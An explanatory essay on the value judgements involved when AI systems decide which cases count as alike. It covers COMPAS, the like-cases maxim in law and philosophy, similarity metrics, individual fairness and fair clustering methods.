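# How AI systems decide which cases count as alike, and the value judgements this involves

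## Treating like cases alike, and why the rule needs a criterion

Many decisions that people now make with the help of software depend on whether two cases are alike. For example, officials in many US states and localities consult COMPAS, a program that predicts how likely a person is to commit another crime, when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants, because it wrongly flagged them as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The scores looked fair on a different comparison, because a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, critics and defenders of the scores could both appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. They disagreed about whether the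 defendants who were alike were those with the same score or those with the same conduct afterwards.

The two comparisons can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in both groups 60% of those with a high score reoffend, as do 20% of those with a low score. In the first group, 50 people have high scores. Sixty members never reoffend, and 20 of them had a high score (one in three). In the second group, 20 people have high scores. Seventy-two members never reoffend, and 8 of them had a high score (one in nine). People with a high score are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who never reoffend are three times as likely to have received a high score in the first group. Soon after the ProPublica article, computer scientists proved that an imperfect tool cannot give equal results on both comparisons when the groups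 reoffend at different rates.

The same difficulty arises in three everyday operations of AI systems. Clustering divides items into groups by similarity, without labels to start from. A ministry might use it to sort ten thousand letters into forty groups. Clustering programs usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer calculate how close the text is to another. Triage sorts people or cases by urgency to decide which to deal with first. A nurse who puts two patients in the same category has counted them as alike in urgency. Deduplication finds items that count as copies of one another and keeps only one. The related task of entity resolution decides whether records in different databases refer to the same person or thing.

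Each operation needs a criterion of likeness, a written or implicit rule by which the system counts two cases as the same or similar. For example, two letters may concern the same road but make opposite demands, and two records may share a name and a date of birth but not an address. The data contain all these similarities and differences, and somebody has to decide which of them count. Designers want relevant similarity, which is likeness in the respects that ought to matter for the decision at hand, and choosing those respects requires a value judgement.

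### The maxim and its critics

The like cases maxim is the principle that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently. Lawyers and philosophers usually trace it to Aristotle. In *Politics*, he reports a common opinion that justice is a kind of equality and that equals ought to receive equal things, then asks in what respect they must be equal. For example, he argues that if flute players play equally well, better birth is no reason to give one of them a better flute. Thomsen, in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, doubts that the maxim in its modern form is really Aristotle's, since the passage scholars most often cite for it seems to concern shares in proportion to desert.

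In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the maxim that like cases be treated alike central to the idea of justice, but called it incomplete. Any group of people will be alike in some respects and different in others, and Hart wrote that the maxim is "an empty form" until someone establishes which of these are relevant. A judge would be unjust to treat red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, and just as unjust to ignore the difference between the sane and the insane. Hair colour and sanity are both real differences between people, and a judge can't determine from the maxim alone which of them is relevant.

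Hart thought it was much easier to decide which cases are alike when applying a law than when judging the law itself. An official can find the relevant resemblances in the law, since people who did what it forbids are alike and nothing else about them counts. A critic of the law has no such text to consult, and people with different moral outlooks may never agree on which resemblances matter. Officials could therefore be perfectly impartial in enforcing a law that bars Black people from public parks, and the law would still be unjust. A program that applies one rule to every case is in the same position as the official, so its consistency is not evidence that the rule picks out the right resemblances. Hart did allow that a law's purpose can sometimes settle which resemblances matter. If a law is meant to relieve poverty, people are alike when their needs are alike, though an office that hands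 out relief still has to decide what to measure as need.

Thomsen illustrates why the criterion matters with a court that adds 25% to the prison term of every offender who has a certain property. The longer terms may be justified if the property is premeditation, but they are clearly unequal treatment if it is having particular parents. Thomsen then distinguishes three things that like cases might share: the facts that give rise to reasons, the reasons themselves, or the set of decisions that the court may permissibly take. Thomsen prefers the last, because cases with different facts can still call for the same decision. On this account, nobody can know that two cases are alike before working out what the court may do in each. Clustering software reverses this order, because it measures shared facts first and its users then treat the cases alike.

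Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim of treating like cases alike adds nothing to the values needed to apply it. Deciding that two people are alike for some purpose requires outside values that determine which people and which treatments count as alike, and those values already settle how to treat each person. If a grant goes to every family below a certain income, a family below that income should receive it because of its income, whatever the neighbours received. Westen also thought that talk of equality led lawyers into confusion and logical errors, and he proposed that they give it up.

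Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. In Chemerinsky's view, equality is still necessary, because without it we could not recognise that a difference in treatment matters at all. Both nonetheless accept that the criterion comes from outside the maxim. Chemerinsky's argument preserves a ground for complaint. A family refused a grant can point to a neighbour who received one and ask what the difference was, without knowing the rule. When software has a secret rule or no written rule, this may be the only question an outsider can ask.

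In discrimination law, a claimant typically points to a comparator, a person who is "similarly situated", lacks the trait that the law protects, such as a certain race or sex, and received better treatment. Suppose an employer dismisses a woman after three late arrivals and keeps a man who was also late three times. Whether he is a proper comparator may depend on whether he had the same job, supervisor and length of service. No comparator will match the claimant in every respect, so a court has to accept some differences, but the comparison proves very little if it accepts too many. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, discusses the same problem under the equal protection clause of the US Constitution. Equality itself provides no standard for deciding whether two people are similarly situated, and Cohen accepts Westen's point that at least some decisions under the clause make sense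 only in light of other constitutional values.

Software testers can create a case for comparison, so they don't need to find a real person who matches. In a counterfactual audit, they change one fact about a case, such as a patient's sex, and check whether the output changes. They must still judge which facts should make no difference.

Leaving a fact out is not neutral either. *Equal Law in an Unequal World* brings together legal scholars who object to the maxim on this ground. If the law may not recognise that some races dominate others, it can reinforce that hierarchy in the name of equality. Derrick Bell held that abstract principles lead to legal results that harm Black people, and Morton Horwitz held that the rule of law creates formal equality while promoting substantive inequality. COMPAS illustrates at least part of the worry, because the dispute about race arose even though race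 is not among its inputs.

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, asks whether two cases that are alike in every relevant respect must be decided the same way. Where reasons fully determine the decision, the maxim adds nothing, because the same reasons produce the same result anyway. It makes a difference only where the reasons allow more than one decision. Suppose any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be proportionate for an armed robbery. One robber has received 10 years, and a second, whose case is identical, receives 12. Since 12 years is not too much for what he did, the second robber can object only that the first received less.

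Marmor finds two grounds for taking that complaint seriously, neither of them strong. Uniform decisions allay the suspicion of bias, but published reasons and appeals may do this better, and a biased judge can nearly always find some way to distinguish the new case from the old. Uniform decisions are also predictable, but predictability brings rigidity, and courts that must choose between values that can't be measured on a common scale may learn something by trying different answers. Marmor calls the result inconclusive. The argument applies directly to software, where many cut-offs resemble the ten-year sentence. For example, a system might require a similarity score of 0.82 for a match when 0.80 would have worked as well. Applying one number throughout has the modest merits Marmor describes, whichever number is chosen.

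Precedent can require judges to disregard real differences between cases. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that a system of precedent treats unlike events and decisions as alike to serve normative goals, and that this may help to create a community. Similarly, airport security scans every passenger's bag although passengers pose different risks, and many people see this equal treatment as fair. In such cases an institution decides to count people or events as alike, and it has to defend that decision by what it achieves. Courts in China now use software to search for similar earlier cases, so the people who design the search make part of that decision.

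### Why counting common properties does not help

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that there is no neutral measure of overall likeness. If he is right, such a measure can't supply the missing criterion. Saying that two things are similar is incomplete until we add in what respect, just as saying that something is to the left is incomplete until we add what it is to the left of. Once we state the respect, however, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. For example, "These are similar in being red" means that both are red. Westen's argument about equality has the same structure.

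Judging whether one pair of things is more alike than another requires choosing which properties to compare and how much each one matters, and Goodman thought that these choices vary with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passenger cares about their destination and owner. Similarly, suppose three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid, and water coloured red with vegetable dye. The plain water and the acid look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

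A mathematical result makes the point precise. In an invented example, three people apply for a hardship grant. A has a yearly income of 20,000 and four children, B has an income of 22,000 and no children, and C has an income of 30,000 and four children. One way to measure how alike two applicants are is to count the properties they share. An impartial count would include every property, meaning every way of picking out some, all or none of the applicants. There are eight ways, and each can be described by income, number of children or both.

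| Applicants picked out | A description that fits them and no others | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Income above 100 | None |
| A | Income below 21 | None |
| B | No children | None |
| C | Income above 25 | None |
| A and B | Income below 25 | A–B |
| A and C | Has children | A–C |
| B and C | Income above 21 | B–C |
| A, B and C | Has applied for the grant | A–B, A–C, B–C |

Every pair shares exactly two of the eight properties, so we cannot rank the pairs by counting shared properties. The pairs would still tie if there were more applicants. Among n things, any two share 2^(n−2) of the 2^n properties, because a group that contains both can include or omit each of the other n − 2. With 20 applicants, any two share 262,144 of the 1,048,576 properties. Dividing the number of shared properties by the number that at least one of the two has also gives the same result for every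 pair, one third.

Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Andersen's story, because by such a count a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Watanabe's later paper *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats it as one example of a relativity that arises from logic and language. Someone who objects that "income above 21" is an artificial property and "has children" a real one may be right, but they are no longer counting properties equally.

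Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers ways to avoid this result. The result doesn't depend on infinity, since it holds for three objects. Another response is to count only a few properties as genuine, but Blumson argues that David Armstrong's well-known version of this leaves each thing with a single property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson settles on giving some properties more weight than others. Counting some properties and ignoring the rest is the special case in which every weight is one or zero.

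Philosophers also disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thought they express how important a property is to somebody, while David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis is right, biologists may have good reason to group the duckling with the ducks or with the swans. But a grant office still wouldn't know whether children or income should count for more, because a property's naturalness has no evident bearing on that question.

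Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, weights each property by the length of a computer program that picks out the things that have it, so that simpler properties count for more. A parameter modelled on temperature controls how much more. At low temperature only the shortest program matters. As the temperature rises towards its limit, all programs count equally and all pairs become equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem. This weighting is principled and might suit a purpose such as compressing data, but simplicity is a poor stand-in for relevance in decisions about people, because a property such as red hair can be easy to describe and still have no bearing on the decision.

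*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) extends a related theorem, known as "no free lunch", to clustering. Under a suitable measure of error, every clustering method performs equally well when its results are added up over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. But nobody faces all possible problems, and in a given field one method can be clearly better because its assumptions fit, so the theorem does not show that all groupings are arbitrary. Also, once somebody has fixed the features and weights, it is a matter of fact which cases lie close together, and a program can get it wrong.

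### What a weight does

Software usually expresses likeness through a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two cases as a number. The best-known formal version of the like cases maxim in fairness research takes such a function as its starting point. For the three applicants, a simple metric is

distance = income gap + w × gap in number of children

where w is the weight of a child. A and B differ by 2 in income and by four children, so their distance is 2 + 4w. A and C differ by 10 in income and have equally many children, so their distance is 10 whatever w may be. The two distances are equal when w is 2. Below that value A is closer to B, and above it A is closer to C. If the office gives like applicants like grants, the value of w decides whose grant A's should resemble.

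With the weight w set to 2, a difference of one child counts as much as a difference of 2,000 in income. Data alone cannot determine w. An office could base it on survey estimates of what a child costs a family, but it would first have to decide that cost is what matters, rather than, say, the number of people who would go hungry.

A programmer who leaves out the weight and just adds the two gaps has still set w to 1, and the effect depends on the units. With income in thousands, A is closer to B (a distance of 6) than to C (10). With income in tens of thousands, the same applicants have incomes of 2, 2.2 and 3, and A is closer to C (1) than to B (4.2).

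A common remedy is to divide each gap by the range of values among the applicants. The distance from A to B becomes 2/10 + 4/4 = 1.2 and the distance from A to C becomes 10/10 + 0 = 1, so A is closer to C. If a fourth applicant then arrives with an income of 25 and ten children, the range for children grows from 4 to 10 and the distance from A to B falls to 0.6. A is now closer to B, even though nothing about A, B or C has changed.

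### Five choices

In practice, a criterion of likeness depends on five choices: which features to compare, how much weight to give each, what threshold or number of groups to use, what quantity the system predicts, and which error its makers regard as worse.

The first choice is which features to record, because a system cannot compare cases on facts that nobody recorded. The grant office above records income and children but not rent, debts or a parent's disability, so its software treats two families who differ only in those respects as identical. With embeddings, the choice is harder to see because no one lists the features. They result from the texts and the task that developers used to train the model.

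A threshold turns a degree of similarity into a yes or a no. With w = 1, the distances are 6 between A and B, 10 between A and C, and 12 between B and C. If the office counts applicants as alike up to a distance of 5, no two are alike. If the limit is 8, only A and B are alike. At 11, A is like both B and C, but B is not like C, so a program that merges matching records needs a further rule to decide whether all three belong together. Goodman noticed the same problem with three two-coloured discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Every two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. The blog essay *Similarity* (2010) describes biologists choosing thresholds. Bacteriologists tended to draw the line for a cluster at 70% similarity, while others chose 90%, 95% or even 99%. Some clustering methods ask for the number of groups instead of a threshold, but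 someone still has to choose that number. The grouping also depends on w. With two groups, A and B are together if w is 1, and A and C are together if w is 3.

Triage systems often rank people by a predicted quantity and treat two people as alike if their predictions match. Hardship is hard to record, so an office might instead predict rent arrears, which it has on file. Arrears would then be a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Even if the model predicted arrears very accurately, it would group families who pay the rent but skip meals with families who are well off.

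Every such system makes mistakes, and its makers can usually reduce one kind by accepting more of another. When an office removes duplicates from a payment list, a loose threshold produces more false merges, in which the system treats two people as one, and someone may lose a payment because a stranger has a similar name. A strict threshold leaves more duplicates, so the office pays some people twice. In triage, a system may rate a case as less urgent than it is under the reference judgement, an error called under-triage. Rating more cases as urgent makes this less likely, but too many urgent ratings lengthen the queue for people who cannot wait. Counting total errors treats both kinds as equally bad, which is itself a value judgement about how much harm each does and who should bear it.

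## Individual fairness: a formula that needs a similarity measure

The best-known mathematical version of the like cases maxim comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. One of their examples was a credit card company that used data about visitors to its website, such as their approximate income and where they shopped, to decide which cards to show them. Researchers now call the proposal individual fairness. It requires that, for any two people x and y,

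D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. M(x) might be an 80% chance of a loan and a 20% chance of a refusal. D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. The similarity metric d gives the distance between two people, from 0 for people who are fully alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. Under the formula, the distance between two people's sets of probabilities can be no greater than the distance between the people.

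The simplest choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this equals the gap between their chances of approval. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 0.8 chance of approval, y's chance must be between 0.7 and 0.9, because the gap can't exceed 0.1.

The formula uses chances because firm decisions would make it far too strict. Suppose eleven applicants stand in a line, each 0.1 from the next. If the lender can only approve or refuse, any two neighbours must receive the same decision, so all eleven must. If the lender may use a lottery, the chance of approval can rise from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other in steps of 0.1. But few institutions hand out loans or university places by lottery. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the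 philosopher Fleisher (2021) mentions a related complaint by Johnson and Jordan, who pointed out in 2018 that a very similar formula would forbid sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

The condition sets a maximum for the difference between two people's chances but no minimum. If a college rejects every applicant, D is 0 for every pair, which is never greater than the distance between them. Treating everyone identically therefore satisfies the condition under any metric. The formula expresses only the half of the maxim that concerns like cases, and it allows a decision-maker to treat unlike cases alike.

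Many procedures meet the condition, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker pick the one with the lowest expected loss. In an invented example, a lender expects to gain 3 from approving x and lose 4 from approving y, and d(x, y) is 0.1. Without the condition, the lender would approve x and refuse y. Under the condition, the most profitable choice is to refuse y and approve x with a probability of only 0.1. If the expected loss on y were 2 instead of 4, the most profitable choice would be to approve x for certain and y with a probability of 0.9. Both choices meet the condition equally well, because the two probabilities differ by 0.1 in each case.

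If d(x, y) were 1, the lender could approve x and refuse y outright, so whoever sets the metric has great power. Dwork and colleagues wanted someone other than the company to set it. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture who is truly alike for the task, or failing that, it would be the best approximation society could agree on. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a metric would be available was one of the most challenging parts of their framework, but noted that lenders already use credit scores and colleges already combine grades with test scores.

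The metric may also account for group membership. For example, if one group has had less access to good schools, society might decide that the group's strongest students are similar to the strongest students in another group, even if those in the first group have lower test scores.

### Asking people who is like whom

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) proposed getting the metric from a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter does not have to state a rule. For example, an experienced admissions officer may recognise that two applicants are similar without being able to write down a formula.

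The arbiter answers two kinds of question. In a comparison, the arbiter says whether applicant a is closer to b or to c. In a numerical question, the arbiter gives the distance between two applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects people to find comparisons much easier, so the method relies on them as much as possible.

The method measures everyone's distance from one applicant, the representative. An arbiter first compares the other applicants to sort them from closest to farthest, then gives a numerical distance for the first and last person in the list. If the two distances are nearly equal, the program assigns the same distance to everyone in between. Otherwise, it splits the list in half, the arbiter gives distances for the ends of each half, and the process repeats. For 1,000 applicants, sorting takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, but the arbiter has to give few numerical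 distances, whereas a full table would contain 499,500.

These answers also give an estimate for pairs that the arbiter never compared. If x is 0.3 from the representative and y is 0.5, then x and y must be at least 0.2 apart, so the method uses 0.2 as its estimate. The true distance could be as much as 0.8, but an estimate that is too low does not break the fairness condition, because it only forces more equal treatment. But it can make the metric useless. If x and y are both 0.4 from the representative, the estimate is 0, even if the arbiter would call them very different. The method therefore repeats the process with several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. If either person is within 0.05 of a representative, the estimate falls short by at most 0.1.

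The last step extends the metric to people the arbiter has never seen. For each representative, a program learns to predict whether a new person is within certain distances, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the predictions are no for 0.2 and yes for the other two, the program rounds down and records a distance of 0.2. It can then compare two new people in the same way as before. Ilvento proves that this works with high probability, apart from a small rounding error, provided a program can learn those predictions.

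The proofs also assume one arbiter, or several who agree on everything. Ilvento does not expect such agreement in practice and would be concerned about any system in which arbiters never disagreed. One remedy is to build a metric for each arbiter and merge the metrics, but choosing how to merge them is another value judgement. If one arbiter puts the distance between x and y at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.6, using the smaller number protects x and y from very different treatment, while using the larger gives the decision-maker more freedom. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

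### Similarity judgements about defendants

Several groups of researchers have asked people to judge defendants from the COMPAS data. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, collected a new set of human judgements and tried to learn people's similarity metrics from them. They assumed that each person's judgements reflect a metric that the person holds, which may not be true of someone who judges case by case, with no settled weights.

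In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants for each community in the study. Their cards gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, but not race. A majority vote determined whether a pair counted as similar, and a tie counted as "not similarly situated". A narrow majority produced the same label as a unanimous vote, so a metric could fit the labels perfectly even if the annotators disagreed a great deal.

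The same study separately measured how much difference in treatment people would accept. Respondents saw pairs that already counted as similar under the community's standard, along with the two risk scores, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. The original formula uses a single number, d, both to measure how alike two people are and to limit how far their chances may differ. Asking two questions makes sense because someone may well think two defendants are similar and still accept a small gap between their scores.

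*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes another experiment, which tests whether the metric should include race. Crowdworkers see two defendants who are very similar under one version of the metric but have very different risk scores, and they judge whether this is fair. If they call it fair, that counts against the metric, because such a difference should seem unfair if the defendants really are alike. The researchers combine these answers into a "badness" score, and if the version with race does significantly worse than one without any disputed features, they conclude that the metric should ignore race. This is a sensible way to find out what crowdworkers think, but a majority of them could be wrong about what is fair.

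### Working without a full metric

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, doubt that people can put a number on how similar two individuals are. They instead ask which individuals are equally deserving, and link them in a "fairness graph". A program then rearranges the data to place linked people close together while also keeping people with similar records close.

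When people from different groups are hard to compare, the researchers rank each group separately and link people who have the same relative rank. For example, specialists in programming languages usually have fewer citations than specialists in machine learning, so the top tenth of one field would be matched with the top tenth of the other. This avoids comparing citation counts directly, but it assumes that people with the same rank in their own groups are equally deserving.

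Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data, data about violent crime in neighbourhoods, and invented data about 1,000 applicants to graduate school. In the invented data, members of one group had inflated test scores because they could afford coaching and repeat attempts. The program received judgements on 5,538 of the 360,000 possible pairings of the 600 applicants in the training set. In the simplest version of this test, it predicted success better than the alternatives and had the lowest and most balanced error rates across the two groups. However, a statistical model, not people, made the judgements, and the researchers had built the inflated scores into the data. The result is good evidence that a program can use correct judgements of likeness, but the test did not examine whether people can supply them.

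*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* describes a compromise in which a metric exists but the learning program can obtain only a limited number of distances. The fairness guarantee then depends on a collection of comparison sets, and whoever chooses that collection decides which comparisons it protects.

### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, and that nobody should use it as the only test. The simplest argument is that a college that rejects everyone satisfies individual fairness, because it treats similar applicants alike, yet capable applicants could rightly complain of unfairness. The same is true of a program that adds an unjustified amount to every defendant's risk score.

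A defender could say that these cases are unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that the applicants' complaint of unfairness seems apt, and that a definition which permits such decisions would do little to make software more ethical. A better defence is that the condition was meant to be combined with minimising the decision-maker's loss, and a college that rejected everyone would have a large loss because it would have no students. But this loss reflects the decision-maker's interests, not the applicants'. The lender in the earlier example gave a profitable applicant a 10% chance because that minimised its loss while meeting the condition. The condition therefore fails as a definition of fairness, though it could still be one requirement among several.

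The arbiters may also be biased without knowing it. Suppose each of them overstates the distance between a Black and a white applicant by 0.1 and also makes random errors. With enough arbiters the random errors cancel out, but the average remains 0.1 too high, so the program may treat the two applicants more differently than it should. Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento had discussed it. Ilvento suggested asking an arbiter whether a feature such as race should affect a judgement. If the answer is no, other arbiters judge the same case with the feature removed or changed, as a counterfactual audit of the arbiters. Ilvento did not regard this as a complete solution, and it cannot detect a bias that enters through other facts on the card, such as an arrest record. Comparing results across groups, as Fleisher recommends, may reveal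 some of the remaining bias.

The third objection is that a metric already contains moral judgements, so we cannot use it to determine what is fair. Fleisher imagines a university whose program learns to prefer white applicants, who are more likely to succeed there because of racism on campus and among employers. At another university, the program learns from a policy that adds points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have had less access to preparation. A white applicant who scored 1400 and a Black applicant who scored 1250 may count as alike under that policy. Each program can satisfy the condition under a suitable metric, so we need a judgement about fairness to distinguish them. Hart and Westen had made much the same point about the maxim itself.

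The best reply, which Fleisher finds promising, is to use the formula as a practical tool rather than as a definition of fairness. Once people have decided which differences matter, they can record their decisions in a single metric, and an auditor can check a very large number of cases against it. Dwork and colleagues point out that this check can use information that the audited program never had.

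The most technical objection concerns values that cannot be weighed on a common scale. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and test scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee prefers the new Claire to the old one but still can't choose between her and Bridget. Fleisher reasons that if the committee can't decide between two applicants, they must be equally far from the ideal student. Bridget must then be as far from the ideal as both the old Claire and the new Claire, yet the new Claire must be closer to it than the old one. No set of distances can meet all three conditions, so no accurate metric exists.

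The proof infers from the committee's indecision between Bridget and Claire that both are equally distant from Alice, and this step is doubtful. By Fleisher's own account, the indecision shows that the two applicants were not equally good to begin with, so they need not be given the same distance. Distances of 0.30 for Bridget, 0.32 for the old Claire and 0.31 for the new Claire are consistent, and the formula does not require the college to admit whoever is closest to Alice. Dwork and colleagues had noted that a credit score can be read as a measure of quality, but that this reading is no longer clear once a metric covers several attributes. The proof works only against a metric that must also express the committee's preferences.

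A weaker version of the worry remains. Somebody still has to choose a number for how different charity work is from science prizes, and no number is correct if the values behind them have no common scale. Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking, but expects that all three applicants would have to tie. They would not, because a partial ranking can put the new Claire above the old one and leave Bridget unranked against both. Its real drawback is that, without numbers, it cannot limit how far two people's chances may differ.

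### Whether likeness has a right answer

Learning a metric suggests that there is a true one to approximate. Some measurement researchers doubt this and regard similarity between people as essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in several conflicting ways. For example, two students may have the same grades although one worked nights to support a family. They are alike in achievement but perhaps not in ability, and an admissions office could reasonably care about either. If similarity is contested in this way, asking more arbiters will not reveal the right answer, and appealing to what society agrees on skips the hardest part. A designer can still state openly which understanding of similarity a metric expresses and test whether it does. Ilvento also hopes that people will agree more easily about specific cases than about fairness in general.

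In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that software cannot settle these questions without human deliberation. They imagine a US mortgage lender whose program accurately predicts who will fail to repay. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her career because she had no affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district with underfunded schools, where lenders once refused loans because of the residents' race. D presents the same credit risk without these disadvantages. The program treats all four alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think it should not, because injustice helped cause the risk for A, B and C, and this should count in their favour.

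Deleting race from the data would not solve the problem, because other facts also indicate race. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature may indicate it, since areas where lenders used to refuse loans tend to be hotter, with more pavement and fewer trees.

A supporter of the formula could reply that the metric can include such disadvantages. But increasing the distance between A and D only permits the lender to treat them differently. To help A, the metric would have to place her close to a lower-risk applicant whom the lender wants to approve. Dwork and colleagues describe adjustments like this for affirmative action. Somebody still has to decide how large the adjustment should be, which requires the kind of deliberation Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach have in mind.

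Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want people to deliberate about individual results as well as the design. An official who sees that an applicant is "high risk" should consider other options, such as a different interest rate, and how a refusal would affect this person. If it is unclear how far injustice has affected the applicant, the official should give them the benefit of the doubt while gathering more information. They argue that this need not paralyse institutions, because a lender can act, for instance by approving more loans, and remain ready to revise the decision.

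Relying on officials here is in some tension with the argument's assumption that their biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it. A public metric has the advantage that outsiders can inspect and dispute it before anyone applies it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also claim that only humans can deliberate in this way until trustworthy artificial general intelligence exists, a prospect they considered distant in 2021. Language models can now argue about such cases in detail, so the claim depends mostly on whether the models' judgements deserve trust.

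*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) proposes giving up mathematically precise definitions of fairness and studying the whole organisation that uses the software, including whether people can appeal. One example is Retorio, a program that assesses job candidates on video. In 2021, Harlan and Schnuck found that it gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Nobody has to judge how similar the two cases are, because the candidate is the same person. The distance is therefore 0, and any difference in the score breaks the condition. But a program that ignored bookshelves and glasses would pass this test even if its scores had nothing to do with how well people do the job.

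## Fair clustering: several definitions of a fair grouping

Individual fairness compares people two at a time, but clustering software sorts everybody at once, so researchers have had to define what makes a whole grouping fair. In *FACROC*, Le Quy, Le Thanh and colleagues (2025) report more than 20 such definitions. Four of them express quite different moral ideas and can give conflicting results even for six people standing on a line.

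### How k-median and k-means form groups

Suppose a city wants to divide its residents among k clinics. The k-median method looks for the k locations, or centres, that give the smallest total distance when everyone goes to the nearest one. The better-known k-means method minimises the total squared distance, so one person who lives 10 km from a clinic counts as much as 100 people who live 1 km away.

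The usual program starts with k centres, often chosen at random. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the middle of its group (the average for k-means, the median for k-median). It repeats these two steps until nobody changes group. Neither step can increase the total distance between people and their centres (squared distance for k-means), but the program may stop before finding the best grouping, so people usually run it from several starting points.

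For example, suppose three red people stand at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, three blue people stand at 10, 11 and 12, and k is 2. If the centres start at 0 and 1, the person at 0 forms one group and the other five form the second. The median of those five is 10, so the second centre moves there. The people at 1 and 2 are now closer to the centre at 0 and switch groups. The centres then move to 1 and 11, where they stay. Four people are 1 away from their centre and two are at it, so the k-median cost is 4.

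Someone has to choose the features, the scaling and the number of groups before the program starts. When Le Quy and colleagues clustered the COMPAS data, they removed names and dates and reduced race to white and non-white. They used seven groups for COMPAS and two for a set of US census records, because those numbers gave the best score on a measure of quality. That score is better when similar people are grouped together, so it depends on the same features and scaling as the clusters. The k-median cost can't be used to choose the number of groups, because it falls to 0 when everyone has their own group.

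### Balanced groups

In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed that every cluster should contain a similar mix of protected groups, such as men and women. They based this on disparate impact, the US legal doctrine under which a rule that never mentions race or sex can still be discriminatory because of its effects. They also considered that engineers often add each person's cluster number to the data for another program. If a cluster contains only men, its number reveals their sex.

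A cluster's balance is the number of people of the less common colour divided by the number of people of the more common colour. A cluster with two red and four blue people has a balance of 0.5, and a cluster with only one colour has a balance of 0. A grouping's balance is the lowest balance among its clusters.

By this measure, the natural grouping of the six people is as unfair as possible. For each cluster to have equal numbers of red and blue people, one cluster must contain one person of each colour and the other must contain two of each. There are nine ways to do this, and all of them have a k-median cost of 30, more than seven times the cost of the natural grouping. The best centre of any such cluster lies between its red people and its blue people, so the cluster's cost is the sum of its blue positions minus the sum of its red ones. Over both clusters, this is always 33 − 3 = 30,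 so we can't use cost to choose among the nine groupings.

Chierichetti and colleagues find balanced clusters in two stages. When there are equal numbers of red and blue people, the program first matches them in red-blue pairs, called fairlets, keeping the distances within pairs as short as possible. It then picks one person from each pair, clusters only those people in the ordinary way, and puts each partner in the same cluster. Every cluster is balanced because it consists of whole pairs. For k-median, the total distance from people to their cluster centres is at most about 3.73 times that of the best balanced grouping. A fairlet can also be larger, with several people of one colour to one of the other, but finding the best fairlets is NP-hard once the ratio reaches three to one, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

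They tested the method on samples of hospital patients, bank clients and census records. As the number of clusters grew, ordinary methods produced at least one cluster of a single colour in four of the six tests. The new method kept the balance of every cluster at 0.5 or above, but with a higher clustering cost. *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (2026) covers k-means when each group's share of a cluster must stay within set limits. If people may belong partly to several clusters and the number of features is fixed, a program can guarantee a clustering cost as close as we like to three times the minimum. Improving on that factor of three is NP-hard, even when all the points lie on a line.

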